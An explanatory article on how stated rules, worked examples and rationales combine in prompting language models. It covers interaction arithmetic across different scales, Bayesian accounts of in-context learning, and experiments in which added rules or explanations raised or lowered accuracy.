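# How examples and stated rules combine in steering language models, and when adding rationales hurts

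## Examples, rules and rationales in a prompt, and what it means for effects to add up

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. The text a person supplies is the prompt, and prompting means choosing that text to get the model to do a task. A prompt can contain a rule, which states what the model should do (also called an "instruction" or "directive"). It can also contain examples, which are inputs paired with their outputs (also called "exemplars", "demonstrations" or "shots"). Many prompts contain both. An example may also include a rationale, which explains why its answer is right.

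The evidence is mixed on whether examples, rules and rationales each add their own share of accuracy. In *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting research, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) call instructions necessary in prompts without examples, but find their benefit "less clear" when examples are included. Rationales raise accuracy a great deal on arithmetic problems and lower it on some classification and reading tasks. These findings raise the questions of whether the effects of rules and examples add up or replace each other, and why rationales sometimes lower accuracy.

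### Five prompts for one task

Suppose a shop wants to sort its customers' messages into "complaint" and "question". A bare prompt gives the message and the names of the two labels, and nothing else:

```
Message: My parcel came with the box crushed. Can you send another?
Label (complaint or question):
```

A rule-only prompt adds a statement of where the line runs:

```
If the customer reports that something went wrong, the label is
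"complaint", even if the message also asks for something. Otherwise
the label is "question".

Message: My parcel came with the box crushed. Can you send another?
Label (complaint or question):
```

An examples-only prompt leaves the rule out and shows two messages with their labels:

```
Message: The kettle stopped working after two days.
Label (complaint or question): complaint

Message: Do you deliver on Saturdays?
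Label (complaint or question): question

Message: My parcel came with the box crushed. Can you send another?
Label (complaint or question):
```

The combined prompt has the rule first and the examples after it:

```
If the customer reports that something went wrong, the label is
"complaint", even if the message also asks for something. Otherwise
the label is "question".

Message: The kettle stopped working after two days.
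Label (complaint or question): complaint

Message: Do you deliver on Saturdays?
Label (complaint or question): question

Message: My parcel came with the box crushed. Can you send another?
Label (complaint or question):
```

And the combined prompt with rationales explains each label before giving it:

```
If the customer reports that something went wrong, the label is
"complaint", even if the message also asks for something. Otherwise
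the label is "question".
```

Message: The kettle stopped working after two days.
Reason: The customer reports a fault in the product.
Label (complaint or question): complaint

Message: Do you deliver on Saturdays?
Reason: The customer asks about the service and reports no fault.
Label (complaint or question): question

Message: My parcel came with the box crushed. Can you send another?
Reason:
```

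How much a rule adds to a set of examples depends on which examples they are. The crushed parcel is a hard case because the customer both reports a fault and asks for something. The rule settles it, but the two examples don't, because each is a clear case of its own category. With a third example, "Why has nobody answered my email?", labeled "complaint", the examples would begin to indicate the same boundary as the rule, so the rule would add less.

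Examples can even convey a task that the prompt never states. Schulhoff and colleagues describe a prompt that pairs "Night" with "Noche" and then supplies "Morning", which implicitly requests a Spanish translation. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, treat examples and written instructions as two ways of expressing a task's meaning, and add that an instruction often conveys more abstract and complete information about the task than any single example.

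Prompts are usually named for the number of examples they contain. Zero-shot prompts contain none, and few-shot prompts contain a small number, typically 10 to 100 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The paper's zero-shot condition included an instruction in plain language. A "zero-shot" score may therefore come from a rule-only prompt, and the experiment may not have tested a bare prompt, with neither rules nor examples.

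### Why models respond to rules at all

These prompts affect only the text that follows them and don't change the model. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the weights as frozen afterward.

How strongly a model responds to a stated rule depends on its training. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word of existing text, and on tasks such as reading comprehension it did much worse with instructions alone than with examples. Instruction tuning, further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, improved results from instructions alone. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a model on more than 60 datasets and tested it on kinds of task they had left out of the tuning. With no examples, the tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot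 GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. OpenAI then added human preferences to the training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters preferred the resulting InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, so the examples made up for part of the missing training.

Models from 2026 almost always follow simple rules, and they score near perfect on IFEval, a benchmark whose prompts mostly contain one or two constraints that a program can check. They do worse on harder tests. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) spread up to three such constraints over a conversation of four to ten turns, and the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of tasks. How much a rule contributes therefore depends on the model and the kind of rule, and results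 from GPT-3 are a poor guide to a tuned model.

### Three ways to add a rationale

"Adding rationales" covers three different changes to a prompt, and a result for one of them need not hold for the others.

The last of the five prompts puts the rationale before the label. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this order in its examples, each of which contains an input, a chain of thought and an output. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the answer. A model given such a prompt tends to follow its format, so it writes a rationale for the new message before giving the label. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) calls this order explain-then-predict. Its opposite is direct answering, in which the model gives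 the label without writing a rationale first.

The rationale can also come after the label, an order Ye and Durrett call predict-then-explain. Because a language model writes from left to right, the explanation it generates cannot change the label before it. The explanations in the prompt's examples can still affect the label, since they come before the model's answer. Both orders predate prompting. *e-SNLI* (2018) describes models that explain and then predict, or the reverse, on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

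A prompt can also ask for reasoning without showing any examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) appended "Let's think step by step" to a question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to extract the answer. On one set of arithmetic problems, this raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7%. The phrase is a rule in the sense above, since it states what the model should do, but it covers only the procedure and doesn't define the line between the labels.

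The three differ in whether the model has rationales in its input, writes one before it answers, or both. With explain-then-predict examples, both are true. With predict-then-explain examples, the input contains rationales, but the model writes its own after the answer, too late to affect it. With the bare request, the model writes a rationale before it answers but has none to copy. If accuracy falls under explain-then-predict, the cause could be the rationales in the input or the one the model writes, and a comparison with direct answering alone will not show which.

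That comparison also has to hold the examples fixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does this by using the same demonstrations in the condition without reasoning, but with the chains of thought removed and an instruction to give only the answer. Such a condition is difficult to create for some newer models because their training leads them to write long chains of thought unprompted. Xu and colleagues had to run one model, GPT-OSS 120B, with reasoning on because it has no setting to turn it off. A model like that has no true direct-answering condition, and any rationales in the examples are in addition to reasoning it would have written anyway.

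### The two-by-two comparison

To find out whether a rule and a set of examples add up, an experimenter needs four of the five prompts: bare, rule only, examples only, and combined. Each gets a score Y, for instance the percentage of test messages that the model labels correctly. The interaction is the joint effect of the two ingredients minus the sum of their separate effects, which simplifies to

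I = Y(both) − Y(rule) − Y(examples) + Y(neither)

Medical researchers use the same formula when they give some patients drug A, some drug B, some both and some neither, as in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*.

Take some invented scores:

| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 60% | 75% |
| **Rule** | 72% | 80% |

Alone, the rule adds 12 points to the bare prompt and the examples add 15. If the two effects added up, the combined prompt would gain 27 points and score 87%. It gains only 20, so I = 80 − 72 − 75 + 60 = −7. Equivalently, the rule adds 12 points without examples and 5 with them, and 5 − 12 = −7.

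If I is zero, the effects add, and the rule changes the score by the same amount with or without the examples. If I is positive, each ingredient helps more when the other is present, and the two are complements. If I is negative, they are at least partly substitutes, because each supplies some of what the other does. These names fit only when both ingredients help. *Not Just a Sum?* classifies combined interventions by the same comparison, but first sets aside cases in which a part does harm, and prompts do contain harmful parts. Suppose a badly worded rule lowers a score from 70% to 65%, good examples raise it from 70% to 80%, and the two together also give 80%. Then I is +5 only because the examples have cancelled the harm done by the rule.

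In the table, the combined prompt beats both of its parts but falls 7 points short of their sum. The literature often reports only the first kind of result. Wei and colleagues, for example, call adding examples to FLAN "complementary" because the examples improved its scores on every group of tasks. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, observe that a task description sometimes does nearly as well as examples, and that combining them often improves performance further. Both are claims that Y(both) is higher than Y(rule), but finding the sign of I also requires the scores for the two prompts that contain no rule.

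The bare prompt is the easiest one for experimenters to leave out, but they need it because a model may comply with a rule that it would have followed anyway. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) checked for this in coding agents in *Harness-IF*, partly by rerunning tasks without the rule. The 12 models they tested followed 72 to 86% of all rules, but each did 3.6 to 7.4 points worse on the rules that ran against its default behaviour.

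A bare prompt can also fail because it does not name the labels, in which case the model may answer sensibly in the wrong words and score close to zero. The rule and the examples are then each credited with revealing the labels, the sum counts that credit twice, and I comes out heavily negative. To avoid this, all five prompts above contain the words "complaint or question". Wording that affects the form of the answer can change scores substantially. In Kojima and colleagues' zero-shot runs on a set of yes-or-no questions, changing the phrase that extracts the answer moved the score from 12.7% to 54.3%.

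I is also noisy because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. With 250 separate test messages for each prompt (the size of Ye and Durrett's test sets), the standard error of I in the invented table is about 5.6 points, too large to distinguish −7 from zero. With 2,000 messages for each prompt, it drops to about 2 points. The choice and order of examples also add noise. Schulhoff and colleagues note that reordering examples can move accuracy from below 50% to above 90% on some tasks, so results from one set of examples in one order are weak evidence.

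### Points, ratios and ceilings

The sign of I can depend on how the experimenter counts. Suppose the bare prompt scores 40%, the rule alone 60%, the examples alone 60%, and the combination 84%. In points, each part adds 20, the sum predicts 80%, and 84% makes them complements. In ratios, each part multiplies the score by 1.5, the product predicts 90%, and the same 84% makes them substitutes. Counting errors reverses the verdict once more. Each part cuts errors from 60% to 40%, a third fewer, so the two together should leave about 27%, and only 16% remain. (Odds give yet another scale, with a theory behind it.)

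The scales do not always disagree. When both parts help, a combination that falls short of the sum in points always falls short of the product in ratios of accuracy too. The earlier table's interaction of −7 is negative in points, in ratios of accuracy and in ratios of errors, which makes it a more robust finding than the +4 here. But if both parts have an effect, they cannot be free of interaction in points and in ratios at once, so a claim of "no interaction" applies to only one scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states this for causes in general. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns its medical readers that neither scale reveals a mechanism. I would be negative if the rule and the examples carried the same information, but other causes can also make it negative.

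One of those causes is that scores cannot exceed 100%. If the bare prompt scores 90%, the rule alone 96% and the examples alone 97%, adding both gains to the bare score predicts 103%, so even a perfect combined prompt gives I = −3. The same problem appears in research on the attentional blink, a lapse in which people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* surveys experiments on whether a harder first target makes the lapse worse. The curves converged near the 100% limit in every experiment that found such a link, and in none of the others.

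This is a practical concern for current models. On a benchmark like IFEval, frontier models score close to perfect with the stated constraints alone, so examples can add almost nothing. If examples help at all without the rule, *I* must therefore be negative. On a harder test such as ComplexIF, *I* can be positive or negative.

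## Theories of when a rule and examples add up or overlap

Under a prominent theory of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a prompt, the effects of a rule and of examples should add up, though on the scale of odds rather than in percentage points. The theory treats a prompt as evidence about which task its author wants. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace the ability to ordinary training on text. To predict how a document continues, a model has to infer what kind of document it is. Short biographies, for instance, often give a name and then a nationality. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that has learned this pattern completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the two examples have made giving a person's nationality more probable than other candidate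 tasks.

### Adding up the evidence

Take just two candidates, the intended task T and a rival R. The odds on T are its probability divided by the rival's. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the task were T, divided by how probable it would be if the task were R. Logarithms turn the multiplications into a sum:

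log-odds of T = b + r + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

Here b is the starting value, for a prompt with neither rule nor examples. The rule adds r, the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and each example adds its own e. Xie and colleagues considered only examples, but *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) gives the rule its own factor, assuming that the rule, the examples and the question are independent once the task is fixed. The sum is the same if the rule is counted as part of the starting odds instead.

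Suppose T is the rule stated in the shop's prompt, that a message reporting a fault is a complaint, and R is the rule that any message with a question mark is a "question". The broken kettle and Saturday delivery examples get the same labels under both rules, so each adds zero. "Why has nobody answered my email?", labeled "complaint", fits only T. If a labeler would choose that label 95% of the time when following T and 5% of the time when following R, the likelihood ratio is 19 and the example adds log 19, or about 2.9.

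### One mechanism, three patterns

Experimenters usually measure accuracy, and accuracy is not a straight line in log-odds. A log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), an S-shaped curve that is steep around 50% and flat near 0% and 100%. Suppose the rule is worth +2 and the whole set of examples is also worth +2. On messages where T and R give different labels, a model that chooses each label as often as it is probable would score as follows:

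| Starting log-odds | Neither | Rule | Examples | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 12% | 12% | 50% | +28 |
| −2 | 12% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 0 |
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 88% | 98% | −28 |

The evidence is the same in every row, yet the rule and the examples look like complements when the model starts at −4, additive when it starts at −2, and substitutes when it starts at 0. With two candidates and two helpful ingredients, the interaction is positive if the bare and combined scores sum to less than 100%, zero if they sum to 100%, and negative if they sum to more. Two experimenters could therefore test the same prompts, one on a weak model and the other on a strong one, and report interactions with opposite signs.

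If the model always gives its more probable label, the effect on the label is all-or-nothing. With a starting value of −3, the label changes only when the rule and the examples are used together. With a starting value of −1, either one is enough to change the label, and adding the other has no further effect. Real test sets mix questions with different starting values, so a measured interaction averages over these cases.

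The theory predicts that odds multiply, which can be tested against scores. In the invented table of the previous section, the bare prompt scored 60% (odds of 1.5), the rule alone 72% (2.57) and the examples alone 75% (3). The combined odds should therefore be 2.57 × 3 / 1.5 = 5.14, or 84%. The combined prompt scored 80%, while adding the percentage-point gains would give 87%. The curve accounts for roughly half of this 7-point shortfall. The rest needs another explanation, such as the rule and the examples containing some of the same information.

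### Examples that fit two rules

Examples that fit two possible tasks equally well don't help a model choose between them, no matter how many the prompt contains. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, illustrate this with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The task could be to name the capital or the largest city. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out the capital, because neither city is one.

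Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built AmbiBench, a benchmark of such cases. Each sentence has two features that could determine its label. If "The hawk is in the canyon" is X and "The director is in the museum" is Y, then X could mean an animal or an outdoor location. A test sentence such as "The hiker is in the meadow" separates the two because it describes a person outdoors. Above the examples, the researchers placed either a rule that named the feature or one that gave the output format but replaced the feature with "[category withheld]".

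With the feature withheld, people and many models scored about 50%. With it stated, people scored 100% on all but one of the six tasks, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 came close. Most other models did poorly, so the rule settled what the examples left open only for models able to use it. How likely a feature seemed at the outset also mattered. When the feature was whether the sentence contained a negation, people scored 100% even with it withheld, presumably because a negation stands out to them. The experiment had no rule-only prompt, so it cannot show the sign of the interaction between rule and examples.

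In a second experiment, the researchers never named the feature and supplied up to 20 examples in which the two features varied separately. Text-davinci-002 outscored the human participants, but every model fell well short of an ideal Bayesian learner, which answers perfectly once the examples settle the task. Further training on only 272 ambiguous prompts brought an older model, davinci, up to text-davinci-002's level, while the same amount of training on unambiguous prompts had no effect. How well a model weighs examples therefore depends partly on whether its training included cases that required it to.

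Ambiguity can also enter a prompt by accident. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two examples of a command that creates cloud storage for a named user. Both users had Japanese names, and both commands set the server region to one in Japan. For users with American, Greek or Indian names, the model sometimes changed the region, most often for the American names. Adding one example with a name of the same origin as the new user's nearly eliminated the problem.

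Newer models are still sensitive to this. Tong and colleagues asked two Qwen3 models which sport their benchmark assigned to a country. Some prompts used ambiguous examples, which fit several rules, and others used identifying examples, which pointed to one. With eight examples, the larger model scored 20% when they were ambiguous and 60% when they were identifying. Going from two to eight examples raised its accuracy by 18 points with identifying examples and lowered it by 6 points with ambiguous ones. The two sets contained different country–sport pairs, though, so they may have differed in more than ambiguity. Identifying examples also did better on a second task, matching companies with people. But the larger model's accuracy with them fell from 94% to 85% as their number rose, which the theory does not predict.

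A controlled version removes most of these doubts. Tong and colleagues trained small networks to tell whether examples showed addition, subtraction or multiplication, all modulo 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three operations, so it adds no evidence. An example on which the three disagree adds 5.4 to the log-odds on average (the answers contained a little noise). The networks' error in identifying the operation fell from 50% with one example to 0.3% with 64 when the three operations disagreed on every example, and from 66% to 5% when they disagreed on only a quarter.

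### Rules that leave something open

Rules can be ambiguous too. The shop's rule does not settle whether a customer who ordered the wrong size is reporting that something went wrong, and a rule may not specify the format of the answer. With more than two candidate tasks, the interaction depends on which rivals the rule and the examples each eliminate. Suppose T, R₁ and R₂ are equally probable, so the bare prompt gives T a probability of 33%. The rule eliminates R₁ and the examples eliminate one rival, so either alone raises T's probability to 50%. If the examples also eliminate R₁, the combined prompt stays at 50% and the interaction is −17 points. If they eliminate R₂ instead, the combined prompt reaches 100% and the interaction is +33 points.

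Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, 2026) tested this with messages to an office. Each message had six yes-or-no properties, such as whether it requested a payment. A hidden filing rule used exactly two of them, so there were 60 possible rules. A broad note named one of the two properties and left 20 candidates, while a specific note left two. They measured a note's worth as the number of extra examples that would reduce prediction error by the same amount.

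| Note | Examples already in the prompt | Ideal Bayesian | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | ≤ 0 |
| Broad | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Specific | 0 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Specific | 2 | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 |

Both models reasoned before answering. The broad note doesn't help alone because a quarter of the 20 rules it leaves send any given message to folder A, the same share as among all 60. It starts to help when there are two examples. This interaction is small, but it avoids the problem in the three-pattern table, because something that has no effect alone and helps in combination is a complement on every scale, whether points, ratios or odds.

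A rule that covers the whole task behaves differently. Nguyen and colleagues mathematically analyzed a task defined by five unknown numbers. A rule that gives all five to within about 0.1 reduces error as much as 106 examples when the prompt has none, and as much as 103 more when it already has 100. But extra examples help little by then. The rule cuts the expected squared error from 50 to 0.05 at the start, but only from about 0.05 to 0.03 after 100 examples. Measured by error, the rule and the examples are therefore close substitutes. A rule that gives only three of the five numbers matches more examples as the prompt grows, from 3.2 at the start to 44 after 100, because until then the two missing numbers account for most of the error.

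Doubt about a rule has a similar effect. If there is a 10% chance that the complete rule belongs to some other task, its worth before the learner has seen any examples drops from 106 examples to 4.7, and making the rule more precise barely helps. After the learner has seen 100 examples and can check the rule against them, the rule is worth 83.5 examples. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a rule that might be wrong should come with examples.

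### How closely models follow the formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula of this kind to real behaviour. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, up to 128 examples of answers that matched a persona it normally avoids, such as a narcissist. They also shifted its starting odds by activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Their formula is

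log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, averaged over five personas. It also predicted how many examples would tip the model into the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

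This is good evidence that a shift in starting odds and a set of examples can add in log-odds. It is weaker evidence about prompts, because a steering vector is not a written rule. The fit also required changing the simple theory to give N an exponent below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. If α were 0.5, four examples would have only twice the effect of one.

Nguyen and colleagues tested written statements directly, using prompts that listed a few noisy numbers, stated how the underlying mean had been drawn, and asked for the next number. For an ideal Bayesian, the most precise statement was as informative as 34.6 examples. For GPT-6 Sol, it was as informative as 10 examples without reasoning and 35 with reasoning, and for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.8 and 35. With reasoning, four of the six models tested had almost exactly the ideal error. These results depended on explicit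 wording. When the prompt gave the mean only as "about" some value, "give or take" another, Haiku 5.5 repeated the stated value in 71% of the replies in which it reasoned, often where it should have given more weight to the examples. Everyday rules are closer to this loose wording than to a stated probability distribution.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, likewise found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on a prompt, and that reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improve their updates. The formula therefore describes what current models can work out step by step better than it describes how they answer directly.

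### Independent evidence and familiar tasks

Shuffling examples changes a model's scores, which would not happen if the examples added up as independent evidence, because a sum is the same in any order. Even in the artificial language that Xie and colleagues built to match their theory, reordering the same four examples moved accuracy by 10 to 40%. A related test is whether a model's predictions drift as it extends a series with its own predictions. If the order of the series carries no information, a Bayesian learner's later predictions should not drift on average. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that models of the time passed this test on short series and failed it on longer ones.

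The rule and the examples may also depend on each other, because people often pick examples to illustrate a rule they have just written. Such examples tend to rule out the same alternative interpretations as the rule. In a simpler case, a rule copied into 50 records is still one piece of evidence. Tong and colleagues trained small networks on data with this structure and found that the networks responded to the number of distinct wordings, with no detectable effect from the number of copies.

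The other main assumption is that the model already knows the task. A candidate task that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, and in Xie and colleagues' simulations, networks failed on tasks from outside their training data. Tong and colleagues extend the theory in two ways, one of which covers a familiar task with an unfamiliar rule, as when a speaker of Indian English writes "revert" to mean "reply". If training never paired that wording with the task, r is minus infinity and the formula breaks down, so they assume the rule carries a finite penalty instead. Enough examples can outweigh a single fixed penalty, but a new odd wording in every example keeps adding penalties. In a test on Qwen3-235B, the prompts showed additions written with the wrong operator. As examples accumulated, the model's confidence in the right answer settled if the wrong symbol was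 always ×, but stayed erratic if the symbol varied. The test used a single sum, so it is only an illustration.

The opposite case is an unfamiliar task that breaks down into familiar steps. The model only has to identify each step, not the whole task, but errors in the steps accumulate. Tong and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model do seven-digit additions by following a plan. A plan made of operations the model had practised gave steadier results than one containing operations it could not do reliably. The second plan did worse than answering directly.

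A last objection is that the theory can accommodate almost any result. Nobody observes b, r and e separately, and with a suitable starting value the formula can yield a positive, zero or negative interaction. The formula also has no term for interference between the mechanisms that handle rules and those that handle examples, a possibility Lampinen and colleagues raise. To test the theory, an experimenter has to estimate the terms from some prompts and use them to predict the scores of other prompts, as Bigelow and colleagues did with steering.

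## Experiments that cross rules with examples

In *Show and Tell*, Bohr (2025) ran all four cells of the two-by-two comparison on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a recent Google model, although the aim was to control the style of its answers, not their accuracy. The model wrote the same small Python program 40 times under each of four system prompts (text that a developer places ahead of the conversation). The program had to read a folder of data files, check their columns, calculate three statistics and save the results.

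Models tend to pad programs like this with comments and error checks. The rule asked for "the minimum code that works", with no defensive coding unless the task required it. It also ruled out docstrings, the notes that describe what a function does, unless a function's purpose was unclear. The examples were two short functions under the heading "Good code example". One system prompt contained the rule, one the examples, one both, and the last was empty. After each first version, Bohr asked the model to improve its own program for readability, maintainability and error handling. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

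| Average tokens | Neither | Rule | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2,560 | 1,113 | 2,036 | 759 |
| Added in revision | 266 | 175 | 268 | 126 |
| Growth in revision | 10% | 16% | 13% | 17% |

Nearly all the programs worked (317 of 320), so accuracy hardly varied.

Bohr calls the effects on length additive but did not estimate an interaction, which can be calculated from the four averages. The rule alone shortened programs by 1,447 tokens and the examples alone by 524. If the effects were additive, the combined prompt would shorten programs by 1,971 tokens, to 589. They averaged 759, which is 170 tokens longer, so the rule and the examples look like partial substitutes.

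Comparing ratios leads to the opposite conclusion. The rule cut the programs to 43% of their original length and the examples cut them to 80%, so together they should cut them to 35%, or 885 tokens. The actual programs were 14% shorter than that, which makes the rule and examples complements on this scale. Neither gap looks like noise. Based on the spread of the 40 runs, the 170-token gap has a standard error of about 51 tokens, and the 14% gap has one of about 3 percentage points. The effects are therefore not additive on either scale, since the combined reduction is smaller than predicted in tokens and larger than predicted in ratios. A company that pays by the token would care about the token counts. Ratios make more sense if the rule and examples each remove a share of the remaining padding, because examples can't remove a comment that the rule has already removed.

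In the revision, the examples alone did not restrain growth. Programs gained 268 tokens with them and 266 without. Adding the examples to the rule reduced growth from 175 tokens to 126. Bohr concludes that a rule keeps working as a program expands, while examples only set the program's starting form. If examples restrain growth only alongside a rule, the two are complements on any scale, but the evidence here is weaker than for the first version. The interaction is 51 tokens, with a standard error of about 30. Programs written under the rule also grew more than the others relative to their starting length.

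The experiment covers one model, one task, one rule and one pair of examples. One of the two example functions calculates the same three statistics that the task required: the total number of events, the number of unique users and the average value for each type of event. Some of the shortening may therefore come from copying a compact solution rather than imitating a compact style.

### Two accuracy experiments with opposite signs

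The fullest crossed results on correctness are older. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 language tasks. Each task had a definition, which is a rule for turning input into output (57 words on average), along with correct examples, incorrect examples and a short explanation of each example. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an earlier Google model, on 757 of the tasks and tested it on 119 others, repeating the training for each combination of these elements. The closest condition to a bare prompt gave only the dataset's name and the task's category. Scores are in ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

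| Correct examples | No definition | Definition | Added by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 45.0 | 23.8 |
| One | 43.9 | 52.4 | 8.5 |
| Two | 49.3 | 54.3 | 5.0 |
| Four | 49.8 | 53.5 | 3.7 |

The definition added less as the number of examples increased. With two examples, the interaction was 54.3 − 45.0 − 49.3 + 21.2 = −18.8, so the definition and the examples were largely substitutes.

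Floor and ceiling effects account for some of that interaction. The score with neither the definition nor examples was 21.2, lower than the 28.5 that Wang and colleagues got by copying the output of a random example, so the model often gave the wrong kind of answer. The interaction calculation counts the gain from fixing that twice, once for the definition and once for the examples. Starting from 28.5 instead would shrink the interaction to −11.5. Full additivity would also have required a score of 73.1, close to the 74.3 that a larger T5 reached when trained directly on the test tasks.

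The S-shaped curve from the previous section cannot explain the shortfall either. Treating ROUGE-L roughly like a percentage and multiplying the odds predicts a combined score of 75, or 66 if 74.3 is the real maximum, but the actual score was 54.3. The most likely remaining explanation is that the definition and the examples gave the model some of the same information.

Each cell in the table comes from a separately trained model, but Wang and colleagues also tested every model on the other kinds of prompt. The model trained on a definition with two examples scored 12.4 when the test prompt contained neither, 42.1 with the definition, 49.0 with the examples and 54.3 with both, an interaction of −24.4 within a single model. A model trained on definitions alone gained only 1.4 points when two examples were added to the test prompt, so the value of examples depended heavily on whether training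 had included them.

The other parts of the prompt had little effect. Adding two incorrect examples to the definition and the two correct ones left the score at 54.3, and adding explanations as well lowered it to 52.6. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work had also found that explanations did not help models that were too small.

Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*, took ten datasets from the same collection and got the opposite sign. They tested four models that had only learned to predict text, using four examples and 100 test inputs from each dataset:

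| Model | Neither | Rule | Examples | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl | 0.9 | 0.4 | 28.1 | 30.4 | +2.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4.2 | 2.3 | 34.9 | 37.1 | +4.1 |
| OPT-30B | 4.4 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 40.9 | +5.8 |
| OPT-66B | 4.7 | 0.7 | 39.6 | 43.7 | +8.1 |

(The interactions have a standard error of a little over 2 points if the four scores are independent, so the first is not clearly different from zero.)

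The rule lowered every score when used alone and raised every score when examples followed it. This is probably because an answer on the eight classification datasets counted only if it matched the expected label exactly, and a model that merely continues text may not respond to a task description with a bare label. Examples show the form of a reply, and once the replies have that form, the content of the rule can affect the score. T5 did not have this problem because it had learned to respond to definitions during its training on 757 tasks. The positive sign in the second table therefore reflects the behavior of untuned models more than how rules and examples combine in general, and current models are more like the trained T5.

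### Rules that lower accuracy

Ajith, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *InstructEval*, found that adding an instruction to a prompt that already had examples could lower performance. They tested 13 open models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters on nine tasks, comparing seven ways of choosing an instruction. These included using no instruction, writing "Complete the following task:", taking a hand-written instruction from a public collection, and searching for one automatically. They scored each method by its percentage difference from the average of all seven.

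On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, prompts without examples scored 22% above average with hand-written instructions and 26% below average with no instruction. When the prompts included examples, the two scores were within 1% of each other, so the examples supplied nearly everything the instructions had.

Across the nine tasks, hand-written instructions did best on six when there were no examples. With examples, prompts without an instruction beat prompts with a hand-written one on six. Most of these differences were small, under 2.5 percentage points on four of the six tasks. The largest was on sorting tweets by emotion, where prompts without an instruction scored 5.9% above average and prompts with a hand-written one scored 4.4% below. Ajith and colleagues suggest that an instruction the model fails to understand acts as noise. That is plausible for models of this size and period, which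 mostly had no training in following instructions. In Shivagunde and colleagues' results, adding a task instruction to examples helped all ten models. The gains were largest, at 6 to 8 points, in two large Llama-2 models and one model tuned on instructions.

Newer models follow rules far better, but a rule can still make them worse at the task. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, using constraints that should have made no difference. They took tasks that a model had already solved, added five features of its own solution as requirements, such as its length, method or keywords, and ran the model again. The model could have scored 100% by repeating its first answer.

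None of the 21 models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, keeping 96.7% of its successes in mathematics, 92.6% in coding and 85.0% on questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94.3% in mathematics but only 50.8% in coding, despite scoring 90.9% on IFEval. When the researchers varied the number of required keywords from 1 to 16, eight models used the keywords more than 94% of the time on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

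This is hard to fit into the theory that treats a prompt as evidence. Under that theory, a constraint the model would have met anyway should have almost no effect, because it carries almost no information about the task. Qi and colleagues found that the model attended more to the constraint text when it failed than when it succeeded, and suggest that the constraints distract it from the problem.

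The headline figures overstate the damage, though. The test uses only tasks the models had already solved, so changing the prompt can only lower the score, and some answers will become wrong whenever the wording changes. As a control, the researchers reworded the mathematics tasks for six models, making the tasks as long as the constrained versions without adding any constraint. The models lost 5.4% of their successes on average, compared with 10.6% with the constraints, so about half the loss came from rewording alone.

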